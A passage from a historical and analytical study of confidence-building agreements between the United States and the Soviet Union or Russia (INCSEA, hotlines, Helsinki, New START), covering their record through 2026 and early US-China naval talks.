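- harmful interference with the other side's operations in areas that the two governments had agreed to treat with special caution

The agreement also set up a joint military commission to meet every year. No such commission had existed when a sentry shot Major Nicholson in 1985. An army officer could now raise a complaint with his Soviet counterparts, much as a naval officer had since 1972.

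This is what Schmitter calls spill-around, because the governments took on more subjects without giving any joint body more authority. Each new agreement had its own text and its own officials, and all of them dealt with accidents or misreadings between armed forces. If cooperation had spilled over into politics, the annual naval meetings might, for example, have persuaded the two governments that they could not manage collisions without also limiting the number of ships. In a speech at Murmansk in October 1987, Gorbachev proposed restricting naval activity in northern waters, but Washington refused. After fifteen years of INCSEA, the US Navy was as unwilling as ever to accept limits on where it sailed or what it carried.

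The dates also count against the idea that cooperation spread by itself. Between the merchant-ship protocol of 1973 and Gorbachev's arrival in power in March 1985, Washington and Moscow added the 1976 protocol, the hotline's facsimile machines and almost nothing else of this kind. The risk reduction centres, the launch notices, the agreement on dangerous activities and all eight of the other naval agreements followed between July 1986 and December 1990. A change in Soviet policy is a good explanation for this burst. The older agreements probably explain the form of the new ones, since the negotiators had a working text to copy.

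### The broad pacts of détente

Nixon and Brezhnev also tried to agree on how their countries should behave in general. On 29 May 1972, four days after INCSEA was signed, they signed the Basic Principles of Relations, which listed twelve principles. They promised to conduct relations on the basis of "peaceful coexistence", exercise restraint, avoid military confrontations and not seek "unilateral advantage" at each other's expense.

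The two governments read these words differently. Soviet leaders most valued American recognition of their country as an equal. In their doctrine, peaceful coexistence meant avoiding war between states while the struggle between social systems went on, so Moscow could keep helping revolutionary movements abroad. American officials took restraint to mean that the Soviet Union would stop exploiting conflicts in Africa, Asia and the Middle East.

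The civil war in Angola showed the difference in 1975. The Soviet Union armed one side and helped Cuba send troops. Washington saw this as a clear attempt to gain a unilateral advantage. Moscow saw it as legitimate aid to a liberation movement, and could also complain that the Americans were squeezing it out of Middle Eastern diplomacy. The Basic Principles did not provide for meetings to settle such disputes, and photographs could not show whether a government had sought an advantage. Neither side formally renounced the document, but it had little influence on either by the time Soviet troops entered Afghanistan.

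The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in the United States in June 1973, fared little better. Alpha History's *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War (1973)* notes that the agreement contains few specifics. The two governments promised to avoid situations that could lead to nuclear war, not to threaten each other or third countries, and to consult urgently if a nuclear conflict seemed possible.

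Moscow had first proposed that the two powers unconditionally renounce the use of nuclear weapons against each other. Kissinger found this unacceptable because NATO relied on the threat of American nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet attack on western Europe. Over more than a year of negotiation, he turned the proposal into what he later called a "somewhat banal" statement in favour of peace. He still thought it marginally useful because, in his reading, the Soviet Union could no longer attack NATO or intervene in the Middle East without violating the agreement, and the United States had a kind of legal basis for opposing a Soviet attack on China.

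The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War was less than four months old when the October 1973 war began. The two governments consulted, and Kissinger flew to Moscow on 20 October to work out a cease-fire. Four days later, Brezhnev wrote that the Soviet Union might have to act alone, and the United States put its forces on alert in response. Each government could accuse the other of breaking the agreement, but neither gained much by doing so.

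These pacts were vague as well as broad, and they had no regular procedure for complaints, so breadth alone may not explain why they failed. A broad agreement with definite duties might have done better, although two rivals would have found it much harder to sign.

### From Helsinki to Stockholm

The best evidence that modest measures can grow comes from Europe. On 1 August 1975 the leaders of 35 countries signed the Helsinki Final Act, a political document covering borders, trade, human rights and security. They promised to announce any manoeuvre of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. Each government could choose whether to invite foreign observers. On Soviet territory the promise applied only within 250 kilometres of the western borders.

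These measures were weak, and the signatories did not always honour them. American officials complained that the Soviet notice of Zapad-81, a very large exercise in 1981, left out the number of troops. But the signatories had agreed to hold follow-up meetings, and in 1983, at the one in Madrid, they called a new conference on military confidence-building. It opened in Stockholm in January 1984, weeks after Soviet negotiators had walked out of the talks on nuclear missiles in Europe, and produced much stronger measures in September 1986.

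| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for notice | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Observers | At the host's discretion | Compulsory invitations from 17,000 troops |
| Soviet territory covered | A 250-kilometre strip | Everything west of the Urals |
| Inspection | None | On demand, up to three a year in each country |

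The last row shows the most important change, Soviet acceptance of inspection on its own soil. The Soviet Union had treated such inspection as a cover for spying since the 1950s, but in August 1987 American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk. By the end of 1990 the Helsinki states had added further measures, and the two alliances had signed a treaty to cut their tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe.

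The small measures of 1975 may have helped produce the large ones, since some of the growth came before Gorbachev. The follow-up meetings kept the two sides discussing the subject through the worst years, and in 1981 Brezhnev conditionally offered to extend the zone to the Urals. But the Stockholm talks were stuck on inspection until August 1986, under Gorbachev, when Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, came to the conference and accepted it.

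By then Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy on much more than manoeuvres in Europe. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control* describes his view that neither great power could be secure unless the other was too, whereas Khrushchev had often presented peaceful coexistence as a tool in the struggle against capitalism. Between 1985 and 1987 Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests and let American scientists bring seismic equipment to the Soviet Union. The Helsinki process required neither step. If the same government became willing to admit foreigners to nuclear sites and army exercises at about the same time, the most likely cause is a decision at the top that affected both.

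The Helsinki process therefore shows that regular meetings can keep a modest agreement ready for a change in politics, but it is weaker evidence that the agreement helps cause that change. The Final Act had political effects inside the Soviet bloc, where dissidents in Moscow and Prague used its human rights promises against their own governments, but the notices of military manoeuvres had nothing to do with that. Western governments had also insisted on keeping military security and human rights in one process, which was the kind of linkage the navies had spent fourteen years keeping out of INCSEA.

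### Nye on learning

Joseph Nye, an American political scientist who had earlier studied regional integration, thought both governments had learned from agreements like these. In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, Nye (1987) started from the idea of a regime, a set of principles, rules and procedures around which governments' expectations converge. Other scholars doubted that the idea applied to security, where a government that trusts its rival too much may not survive. Nye agreed that no overall regime governed relations between the superpowers, but he found partial regimes in particular areas. He divided the nuclear relationship into five areas: the destructive power of the weapons, the problem of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race and the structure of the deterrent forces. He found that the two governments had learned more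 in some of these areas than in others.

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, describes Nye's picture as an incomplete mosaic. On this account, partial regimes helped the two sides form habits of reciprocity and exchange the information that compliance required, and governments came to expect negotiations to continue during a crisis. The INCSEA reviews after the invasion of Afghanistan fit this account well, but the 1983 arms talks, which the Soviet side abandoned, do not.

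Nye (2011), in *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?*, says that governments have learned when new knowledge changes what they think their interests are, and their policies change as a result. Much of this learning happened separately on each side. Khrushchev recalled that he could not sleep for several days after first learning the facts about nuclear power, until he became convinced that nobody could ever use the weapons. American leaders did not need an agreement to reach similar conclusions. It took until 1985 for Reagan and Gorbachev to state jointly that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and the 1988 agreement on launches repeats that statement (FAS text).

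Nye argues that cooperation can begin early in one area and late in another. Worry about accidents and loss of control led to the hotline, the 1971 agreement and INCSEA, and a shared interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons led to cooperation from the mid-1960s. In an article for The Huffington Post, he adds that the first formal treaties, on nuclear tests in 1963 and on the spread of weapons in 1968, were easier because both powers could gain from them. Those treaties addressed dangers that lay in nature or in third countries. He also argues that early steps encouraged later ones even though the two countries remained competitors.

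There is good evidence that both navies changed their procedures after hearing complaints, and that officials modelled newer agreements on older ones. It is harder to show that the agreements changed what leaders wanted. By Nye's own account, the two sides came to hold the same beliefs before they cooperated, so the agreements were at least as much a result of learning as a cause of it. In Adler's history of the 1972 treaty on missile defences, the ideas also came first. American experts worked out the theory of arms control in the 1950s and 1960s, and their ideas reached the Soviet Union before the treaty was made.

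A more recent history, *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), casts doubt on how much the two sides had learned in common even by 1991, when they signed START I. The treaty's preamble says that strengthening strategic stability is in both countries' interests. *Negotiating Primacy* argues that each government had its own idea of strategic stability and used it to justify the reductions it wanted from the other. If so, the two sides shared a phrase but not its meaning, much as the signatories of the Basic Principles had with "peaceful coexistence". But START also contained exact numbers, which applied whether or not the two sides agreed about what stability meant.

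### The easy-music objection

In the early 1990s a group of scholars including Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and Oran Young argued that governments mostly keep their agreements without much threat of punishment. When a government falls short, they said, the cause is usually an unclear text, a lack of means or an unforeseen change, and the best remedy is discussion. An INCSEA review closely fits this description.

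Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that governments mostly comply with their agreements, but argued that this may only show that they choose easy ones. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to the music budget have done harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost 75 per cent of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The musicians make equally few mistakes in both, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have chosen easier music. Governments likewise choose which agreements to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect somebody to break.

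The equivalent of difficulty is what Downs and his co-authors call depth of cooperation, the extent to which an agreement makes governments depart from what they would have done without it. They argue that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, and illustrate this with two countries that agree to cut their tariffs. Let each country's benefit in any one year be C if both keep the agreement and N if there is no agreement, and let D be what a country gets in a year when it cheats and the other does not. If the victim responds by suspending the agreement for n years, cheating does not pay as long as

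D − C ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ) × (C − N)

where δ is the value today of a benefit that arrives next year. The left side is the gain from cheating once, and the right side is the loss during the suspension. With an interest rate of 5 per cent, δ is about 0.95, so the multiplier is about 1.85 for a two-year suspension and 19 for a permanent one.

As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. In their example, where both tariffs start at 100 per cent, a two-period suspension is enough to protect a 5 per cent cut, but even a permanent one cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

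Downs and colleagues then looked at arms agreements and called both SALT agreements shallow. The first froze launchers for land-based missiles at about their existing number and allowed more missiles on submarines. SALT II would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Their example of a deep agreement is the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships. Its signatories broke it repeatedly. The Americans built two aircraft carriers about 3,000 tons over the limit, and Japan cheated systematically and often in secret.

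The hotline is about as shallow as an agreement can be by this measure. Neither government gained anything by letting its end fall silent, so D was no larger than C and the agreement needed no enforcement. INCSEA was somewhat deeper. Crews had to stop aiming guns at the other side's ships and buzzing them, and a captain who ignored the rules might still get a better photograph or disrupt a flight exercise. The other navy could retaliate in kind against his country's ships elsewhere, and that was enough because he had little to gain. The negotiators had kept the gains from cheating small by leaving out submerged submarines and fixed distances, where the temptation would have been greater.

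This is a serious objection to taking INCSEA's good record as a reason to expect similar compliance with a demanding treaty. It does not show that INCSEA was useless, and Downs and colleagues grant that a shallow agreement may still bring large benefits. An agreement's depth is how much it requires governments to change. A captain who turns away 200 metres earlier has changed very little but may have prevented a collision between two ships carrying nuclear weapons.

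They also have trouble explaining the treaties of Gorbachev's time. START cut warheads by about 40 per cent and the agreement on medium-range missiles eliminated a whole class of weapons, but neither had strong provisions for enforcement. Both look like deep agreements that needed little punishment. The theory's proponents reply that the baseline had changed, because the arms programmes that the treaties cut belonged to a political system that was disappearing. Nobody, they argue, would measure the depth of NATO by comparing Germany's conduct as a member with its conduct in the Second World War. The reply is reasonable, but it makes their theory harder to test, since almost any deep agreement follows some political change. It also supports the view that Gorbachev's new policy, more than the habit of cooperation, explains why agreements suddenly became stronger after 1986.

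### What the survivors hide

Choosing only agreements that lasted creates a similar problem. The hotline and INCSEA were both narrow and technical, so someone who studies only those two may conclude that narrow, technical agreements survive bad relations. Testing that conclusion requires looking for narrow, technical agreements that failed when relations were bad.

On 24 May 1972, the day before they signed INCSEA at the same summit, the two governments signed an agreement on cooperation in space. It led to the joint Apollo–Soyuz flight of 1975, and they renewed it in 1977. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, Reagan punished Moscow by letting the agreement lapse in 1982. He did so even though it was as technical as INCSEA and the engineers and cosmonauts had got on at least as well as the admirals.

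Other attempts never became agreements, so a list of signed agreements leaves them out. In 1977, American and Soviet diplomats began talks on limiting their navies in the Indian Ocean. The United States broke off the talks early the next year because the Soviet Union had intervened in the war between Ethiopia and Somalia.

Setting up a hotline does not guarantee that rivals will use it in a crisis. North and South Korea set up their first line in 1971. Miller records that when the North challenged a sea boundary in December 1973, American officials discussed at length whether the Koreans should use it. The Arms Control Association reports that North Korea has periodically stopped answering such lines when tension rose, once for almost two years from February 2016.

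| Agreement | Breadth | Fate by the end of 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | One communications link | In use, with newer equipment and added duties |
| Accidental nuclear war, 1971 | Notices of certain incidents and launches | In force; the basis for the 1988 launch notices |
| Space cooperation, 1972 | One field of science and engineering | Lapsed in 1982; a new agreement followed in 1987 |
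| INCSEA, 1972 | Conduct of ships and aircraft at sea | In force; copied by eight other Western navies |
| Basic Principles, 1972 | The whole relationship | Never renounced, but without influence by 1980 |
| Prevention of Nuclear War, 1973 | All conflicts that might turn nuclear | In force on paper, with little effect |
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Borders, trade, rights and security in Europe | Still in effect; its military measures grew much stronger |
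| Risk reduction centres, 1987 | Exchange of notices | In daily use |
| Launch notices, 1988 | All tests of long-range missiles | In use |
| Dangerous military activities, 1989 | Conduct of all forces near each other | In force for two years, in a time of good relations |

Breadth alone does not separate the agreements that succeeded from those that failed. The narrow space agreement lapsed, while the very broad Helsinki Final Act outlasted the Cold War. The last three agreements had hardly been tested by 1991, so their survival until then means little.

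Who loses when an agreement ends may be a better guide to whether it survives. Reagan could treat joint space flights as a favour to Moscow and withdraw them. If he had let INCSEA lapse, American crews would have been among the first to suffer. Cifrino made much the same argument for keeping the 1980 review. But the comparison depends on only a few cases. Washington also kept the space agreement going for more than two years after the invasion of Afghanistan, so something besides who stood to lose must have affected when it ended.

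## The agreements between Washington and Moscow since 1991

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, Russia took its place in the hotline, INCSEA and most other agreements with the United States. INCSEA changed little. A U.S. Navy (2021) document cites it as amended by the 1973 protocol and a 1998 exchange of notes. Its title now refers to waters outside the territorial sea instead of the high seas. This avoids an argument about the economic zones that coastal states can claim out to 200 nautical miles, which the modern law of the sea treats separately from the high seas.

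Safeguards could still fail after relations improved. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Norway. The Norwegians had notified Moscow weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be a missile from a submarine. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The 1988 agreement on launch notices did not cover a Norwegian research rocket, but notices sent under it must also be passed from the office that receives them to the radar crews.

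In June 2000, Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to open a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share data on missile launches. It never opened, partly because the two governments could not settle who would pay tax and who would be liable for accidents. Relations were fairly good at the time, so the plan seems to have failed because neither government needed it enough to resolve these disputes.

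The naval officers stayed on good terms for longer. In May 2012 both delegations met at the Naval Observatory in Washington to mark INCSEA's fortieth anniversary. Winkler, who gave the historical talk, recalls that they toasted it with vodka.

### The naval reviews after Crimea

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, and the United States suspended most military cooperation. The naval reviews continued, but less regularly than during the Cold War, when the two sides met almost every year. An article for the U.S. Naval Institute mentions breaks of several years but doesn't date them. It also mentions a meeting in Newport, Rhode Island, in July 2017.

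Russian aircraft were now making low passes over American ships in the Baltic and the Black Sea. In July 2016 Admiral John Richardson, the head of the US Navy, said the Americans had used that June's review to tell the Russians that such behaviour was "just not helpful", as Stars and Stripes (2016) reported. The newspaper places the review in Naples, but TASS, the Russian state news agency, and the US European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* both place it in Moscow on 8 June.

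Stars and Stripes also mentioned two close encounters in the Mediterranean during the previous month. These apparently happened after the review, so the complaint did not bring the quick change that John Lehman had described in 1983.

The next review on record after the 2017 Newport meeting took place in Washington on 18 July 2019, two weeks before the treaty on medium-range missiles ended. John Warner, who had signed INCSEA in 1972, addressed the two delegations, according to a U.S. Navy (2019) photograph caption. The navies did not meet in 2020 because of the pandemic. They met in Moscow on 25 May 2021 to discuss the past year's encounters between their ships and aircraft, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). Warner died that day, the 49th anniversary of the signing.

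### A link for cyber incidents

In June 2013, nine months before the annexation of Crimea, Barack Obama and Putin met in Northern Ireland and announced three channels for dealing with computer incidents:

- The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical details of malicious software that seemed to come from the other's territory.
- The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which already exchanged missile notices, would carry formal inquiries about serious incidents.
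- The White House cybersecurity coordinator would have a direct voice line to the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council.

The centres were a sensible choice because they already had secure equipment and staff on duty day and night. If American officials found hostile code in a power grid and traced it to Russia, they could use the centres to ask Moscow about it. The Russian government could then investigate, stop the activity or deny it. Neither government promised to stop spying on the other's networks or to accept the other's evidence.

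The best-known use came on 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election. Russian military intelligence had stolen emails from the Democratic Party and from the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, and WikiLeaks was publishing them. Obama had warned Putin in person in September, and the US government had publicly blamed Russia on 7 October.

American officials later told *The Washington Post* and NBC News about the October message. In it, the United States asked Russia to stop and said that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applied to actions in cyberspace. The officials said they had chosen this channel partly to show how serious they were, and they called Moscow's reply noncommittal. Neither government appears to have published the full exchange.

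It is hard to show that the message changed anything. The administration most feared an attack on voter rolls or vote counting, and officials saw none on election day. The warnings may have deterred one, or Russia may never have planned one. WikiLeaks kept publishing the campaign's emails until the vote. In December Obama expelled 35 Russian officials and imposed sanctions, so he evidently did not think the reply had settled the matter.

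The link was meant to clear up misunderstandings, but in October 2016 the Americans believed they knew who was responsible and that the act was deliberate. Their message was a protest, much like the one Jimmy Carter said he had sent over the hotline after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. A better test would be an incident that neither government intended, such as malicious software spreading further than its makers expected. There is no public example of the two governments using the link in such a case.

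The episode also showed how hacking differs from a collision at sea, which both crews can see and film. A government accused of hacking can deny it, and its accuser may have to reveal intelligence sources to prove the charge. Governments can use a link for software incidents to ask a question quickly, but they are much less able to check the answer than they would be after a collision.

It is unclear whether the 2013 arrangement still operates. In April 2022 Oleg Khramov, the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, said Washington had withdrawn from talks on cybersecurity and closed the channel. He seems to have meant a separate set of expert talks that began in 2021.

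### Lines between armed forces

Russia began bombing in Syria on 30 September 2015, in airspace where American pilots were already attacking Islamic State. On 20 October the two defence ministries signed a memorandum on flight safety, which they kept secret at Moscow's request. The Pentagon said the memorandum required crews to behave professionally, specified radio frequencies for them to use and set up a telephone line between officers on the ground. Such a line, meant to stop forces in the same area from colliding or firing on each other by mistake, is called a deconfliction line.

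In April 2017 the Americans used the line to warn Russian officers before firing 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. Moscow announced that it was suspending the memorandum in protest, and did so again in June after an American pilot shot down a Syrian aircraft. Both times the officers were soon talking again. Russia could make a public show of tying the memorandum to other disputes, but its own pilots would have been at risk if the two sides had stopped using the line.

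In February 2018, several hundred fighters, many of them from Wagner, a Russian private military company, advanced on a post in eastern Syria where American special forces were stationed. American officers used the line to call their Russian counterparts, who said that no Russians were involved. American aircraft and artillery then attacked the column and killed many of the fighters, including Russian citizens.

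The call helped prevent a battle between the two regular armies, because the Americans could fire without expecting to hit Russian soldiers. But the Russian officers gave a wrong answer, either because they were lying or because they did not know, and people died who might have lived if Moscow had said they were Russian.

On 1 March 2022, a week into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States opened a similar line between its European Command in Germany and the Russian defence ministry. Staff tested it regularly, but in late November an American official told Reuters that the two sides had used it only once for a real message, when the Americans raised concerns about Russian operations near critical infrastructure in Ukraine. Commanders had fewer reasons to call than in Syria, because American forces were not fighting in Ukraine.

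#### The drone over the Black Sea

On 14 March 2023 two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 surveillance drone over the Black Sea. According to the Pentagon, they dumped fuel on it several times before one of them struck its propeller, and its operators had to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and said the drone had entered airspace Moscow had restricted for the war. The Americans released video from the drone's camera. The day after the interception, the American defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs telephoned their Russian counterparts.

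An INCSEA review would have been a natural place to discuss a reckless approach over the sea, but the agreement defines an aircraft as a crewed one, so its wording did not protect the drone. If the fighters had done the same thing to a crewed American patrol plane, they would have broken the agreement. The narrow scope is a drawback here because the definition covered almost every encounter in 1972 but excludes a growing share now.

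In March 2025 American and Russian delegations in Riyadh negotiated a much broader agreement on the Black Sea. The Insider's *White House says U.S. and Russia have agreed to “eliminate use of force”* quotes the White House statement, in which Washington also promised to help Russian exports of food and fertiliser. The Kremlin said its side of the deal depended on sanctions relief. By November 2026 violent incidents in the Black Sea had surged, according to CBS News' *How the Black Sea front in the Russia-Ukraine war...* (2026). Most of the fighting there is between Russia and Ukraine, so US–Russian rules could have prevented only some of it.

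### The treaties that ended

Washington and Moscow were losing their larger agreements while their officers added telephone lines. The figures for New START come from Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026).

| Treaty | What it required | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces, 1987 | No land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The United States accused Russia of fielding a banned missile and withdrew in August 2019 |
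| Open Skies, 1992 | Unarmed observation flights over members' territory | The United States left in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021 |
| New START, 2010 | At most 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each; up to 18 inspections a year | Inspections stopped in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 |

The Open Skies Treaty limited no weapons and still collapsed, which makes it the hardest case for the view that confidence-building measures last because they do not limit weapons. It required each government to let foreign aircraft photograph its territory, and Washington complained that Russia was restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia. Neither INCSEA nor the hotline required anything so intrusive.

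Renewal rules may also explain part of the difference in the agreements' survival. New START allowed only one extension, which the two governments used in 2021, so keeping its limits in force after that required a new decision. INCSEA renews automatically every three years unless one side gives six months' notice, so it continues if neither government acts.

Nothing has replaced New START. Putin offered to keep respecting its main limits for another year while the two sides negotiated, but Donald Trump declined, as Daryl Kimball recounts in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, wanted China in any new agreement. Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, said in October that talks would also have to take the British and French arsenals into account, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng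 trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí hạt nhân*.

The two governments might still observe the old limits informally. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said Moscow would do so if Washington did. But Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, said he knew of no "gentlemen's agreement", according to the 2026 article *State Department Official*. The article also found no sign that either side had increased its deployments. Without inspections, each government has to rely on its own intelligence to tell whether the other is keeping to the limits.

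On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). There was no timetable, and Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Washington and Moscow had held three rounds of talks on strategic stability under Joe Biden before the Americans broke them off over Ukraine. The new dialogue might restore some of that contact, but it is not a successor to New START.

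### What was still working in late 2026

Neither government is known to have given notice that it is leaving INCSEA, so the agreement is presumably still in force. It is much less certain that officers still use it. There is no public record of a review after May 2021. The navies could have met privately, but the Americans had announced the reviews of 2017, 2019 and 2021, and it would be odd to conceal a meeting meant to reassure people. Attachés may also still pass complaints to each other, but nothing public shows that they do.

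In May 2022 Winkler acknowledged that Russia's invasion of Ukraine could justify withdrawing from the naval agreements, but argued that their negotiators had written them for such a time. The delegations held a review five months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which supports his argument. If the delegations have not met since 2021, the war in Ukraine has interrupted these reviews, the agreement's main procedure, for far longer than any Cold War crisis did.

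Some meetings with Russia have taken place despite the war. The ten parties to a treaty on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean, including Russia and the United States, have met every year since 2022, according to ArcticToday. But ten-party meetings about fishing are politically easier than a visit by Russian admirals to Washington, and INCSEA was supposed to work because its subject was military.

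The evidence that the hotline still works comes only from the Russian side. In 2023 the historian Bernd Greiner told DW that outsiders did not know whether anyone had used it since the invasion. In June 2026 Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said that the "hotlines" between the two countries were still working, according to Moskva 24's *В МИД РФ заявили, что горячие линии между Россией и США продолжают работать*. He did not say whether he meant the leaders' link of 1963. His statement is reasonable evidence that some emergency links work, but not that leaders have used the 1963 link.

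Ryabkov also said that the agreements on advance notice of missile launches and large strategic exercises remained in effect. In August the United States and 40 other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile and space launches, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). Vedomosti's *МИД заявил о несостоятельности призывов США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026) reported that the Russian foreign ministry rejected the appeal and said it was not addressed to Russia. The ministry may have meant that Russia already gives the United States such notice under the 1988 agreement, which would fit Ryabkov's statement. The dispute does not show that the notices have stopped.

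On 5 February 2026, the day New START expired, American and Russian officials meeting in Abu Dhabi agreed to restore a senior military channel suspended since autumn 2021. It connects General Alexus Grynkewich, the American commander in Europe, with General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian General Staff, according to gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026). The title exaggerates the silence, since defence chiefs had telephoned each other during the war, including after the drone incident. The public record does not show how often the two generals have used the channel, or whether they have discussed incidents at sea.

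Keeping an old naval agreement in such conditions seems easier than starting a new one. On 14 September 2026 a Russian corvette fired signal flares towards a Danish military helicopter over the Baltic. Denmark later declined a Russian proposal for an agreement on preventing incidents at sea, according to the Russian embassy, quoted in RT's *Дания отказалась от соглашения с Россией о предотвращении ЧП в море* (2026). Norway, which has had such an agreement since 1990, planned to hold talks with Russia under it by the end of 2026, according to MirTesen's *Норвегия планирует провести переговоры с Россией до конца года*, a repost on a Russian media platform. There is no confirmation that the talks took place.

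## Attempts to repeat the model with China, 1998–2025

Between 1998 and 2015 the United States and China signed a naval consultation agreement, set up telephone links and wrote rules for encounters at sea and in the air. Much of this work followed the American arrangements with Moscow. But China suspended the talks or left calls unanswered in several of the crises the Americans wanted these channels for.

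### The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement

On 19 January 1998 William Cohen, the US defense secretary, and General Chi Haotian, China's defense minister, signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) in Beijing. Its text (U.S. Department of Defense, *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America*, 1998) provides for three kinds of meeting. Delegations led by admirals or generals meet once a year for two or three days, and the two countries take turns hosting. Working groups of experts report to the annual meeting. The two sides can also hold a special meeting about a particular concern if both agree. They keep their discussions confidential, apart from a signed summary.

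The MMCA took its yearly meetings, alternating hosts and confidentiality from INCSEA. Winkler, who advised the US delegation, writes for the U.S. Naval Institute that many of INCSEA's provisions went into the new agreement. That is true of the meetings, but the MMCA has no rules of conduct. It does not require a captain to keep clear of a carrier launching aircraft, or forbid him to aim his guns at it. It only suggests discussing the Rules of the Road, search and rescue, and communication between ships. Kan (2014), in *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, a study for the US Congress, calls it an agreement "to talk about talking". The MMCA also lacks the special signals that the American and Soviet navies used.

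The MMCA's procedure was also weak. Both sides had to agree on every agenda item, so either could block discussion of a near miss. A side that could not take part only had to say so in writing. In 1980 an American lawyer had warned that postponing an INCSEA review might count as a breach, but that argument would be hard to make about the MMCA.

The Americans kept the words "incidents at sea" out of the title of the 1998 agreement with China because the phrase sounded like the Cold War. Randy Schriver, a former State Department official, later said the agreement would otherwise have been called an INCSEA. Washington wanted a friendlier relationship with Beijing than it had had with Moscow, and the text says the consultations will strengthen "the bonds of friendship". But the Soviet navy had valued INCSEA partly because it put the two fleets on an equal footing, and the Americans were now avoiding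 that comparison.

### The collision near Hainan

Chinese fighters began intercepting American reconnaissance planes more aggressively in December 2000, and American officials protested. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese navy F-8 fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, was lost at sea. The damaged American plane landed at a Chinese naval airfield 26 minutes later, and China held its crew of 24 for 11 days.

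The Chinese foreign ministry said the EP-3 had suddenly swerved into the fighter. Admiral Dennis Blair, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, replied that the EP-3 was about the size of a Boeing 737 and flew at about half the fighter's speed. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) judged that the Chinese pilot had probably made a fatal error during a close pass meant to impress or intimidate the Americans. US officials said he had flown within ten feet of their planes before, and had once held up a piece of paper with his e-mail address on it.

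The US and Chinese governments had announced a secure telephone link between their presidents three years before the collision. When Joseph Prueher, the US ambassador in Beijing, was told of the collision that Sunday morning, he tried to telephone the foreign ministry, but it was not accepting his calls, he recalls in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part I*. It took him almost half a day to find someone to talk to, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talks Nearly Out of Control in Early Hours* (2001). Higher-level approaches also failed, and on 2 April President George W. Bush appealed publicly to the Chinese leadership.

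Jiang Zemin, the Chinese president, demanded that the United States accept full responsibility and stop its reconnaissance flights along the Chinese coast. Prueher and Colin Powell, the secretary of state, got the crew released by expressing regret in terms that let Beijing claim an apology and Washington deny making one. The MMCA had no part in this, although the Pentagon suggested that it might offer a forum for discussing the collision. Pedrozo records that the two militaries later used it, at a special meeting in Guam in September and a working group in Beijing in December.

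The Americans also practised linkage. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld barred visits to China by US ships and aircraft and stopped social contacts between the two militaries. A Pentagon memorandum had outlined a complete suspension, but the White House objected.

### Safety talks and a telephone

After the collision, American officers still had trouble arranging MMCA meetings. When they did meet, the Chinese delegates objected to American activity in China's exclusive economic zone, which extends 200 nautical miles from its coast. In 2005 the two sides tried to rescue the safety talks by discussing policy disputes separately, and the following year they made these separate discussions regular, as the Defense Policy Coordination Talks. This deliberate attempt at encapsulation did not work well. The two sides held no MMCA meetings in 2007, and at the next one, in February 2008, the Chinese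 delegation again wanted to discuss policy differences.

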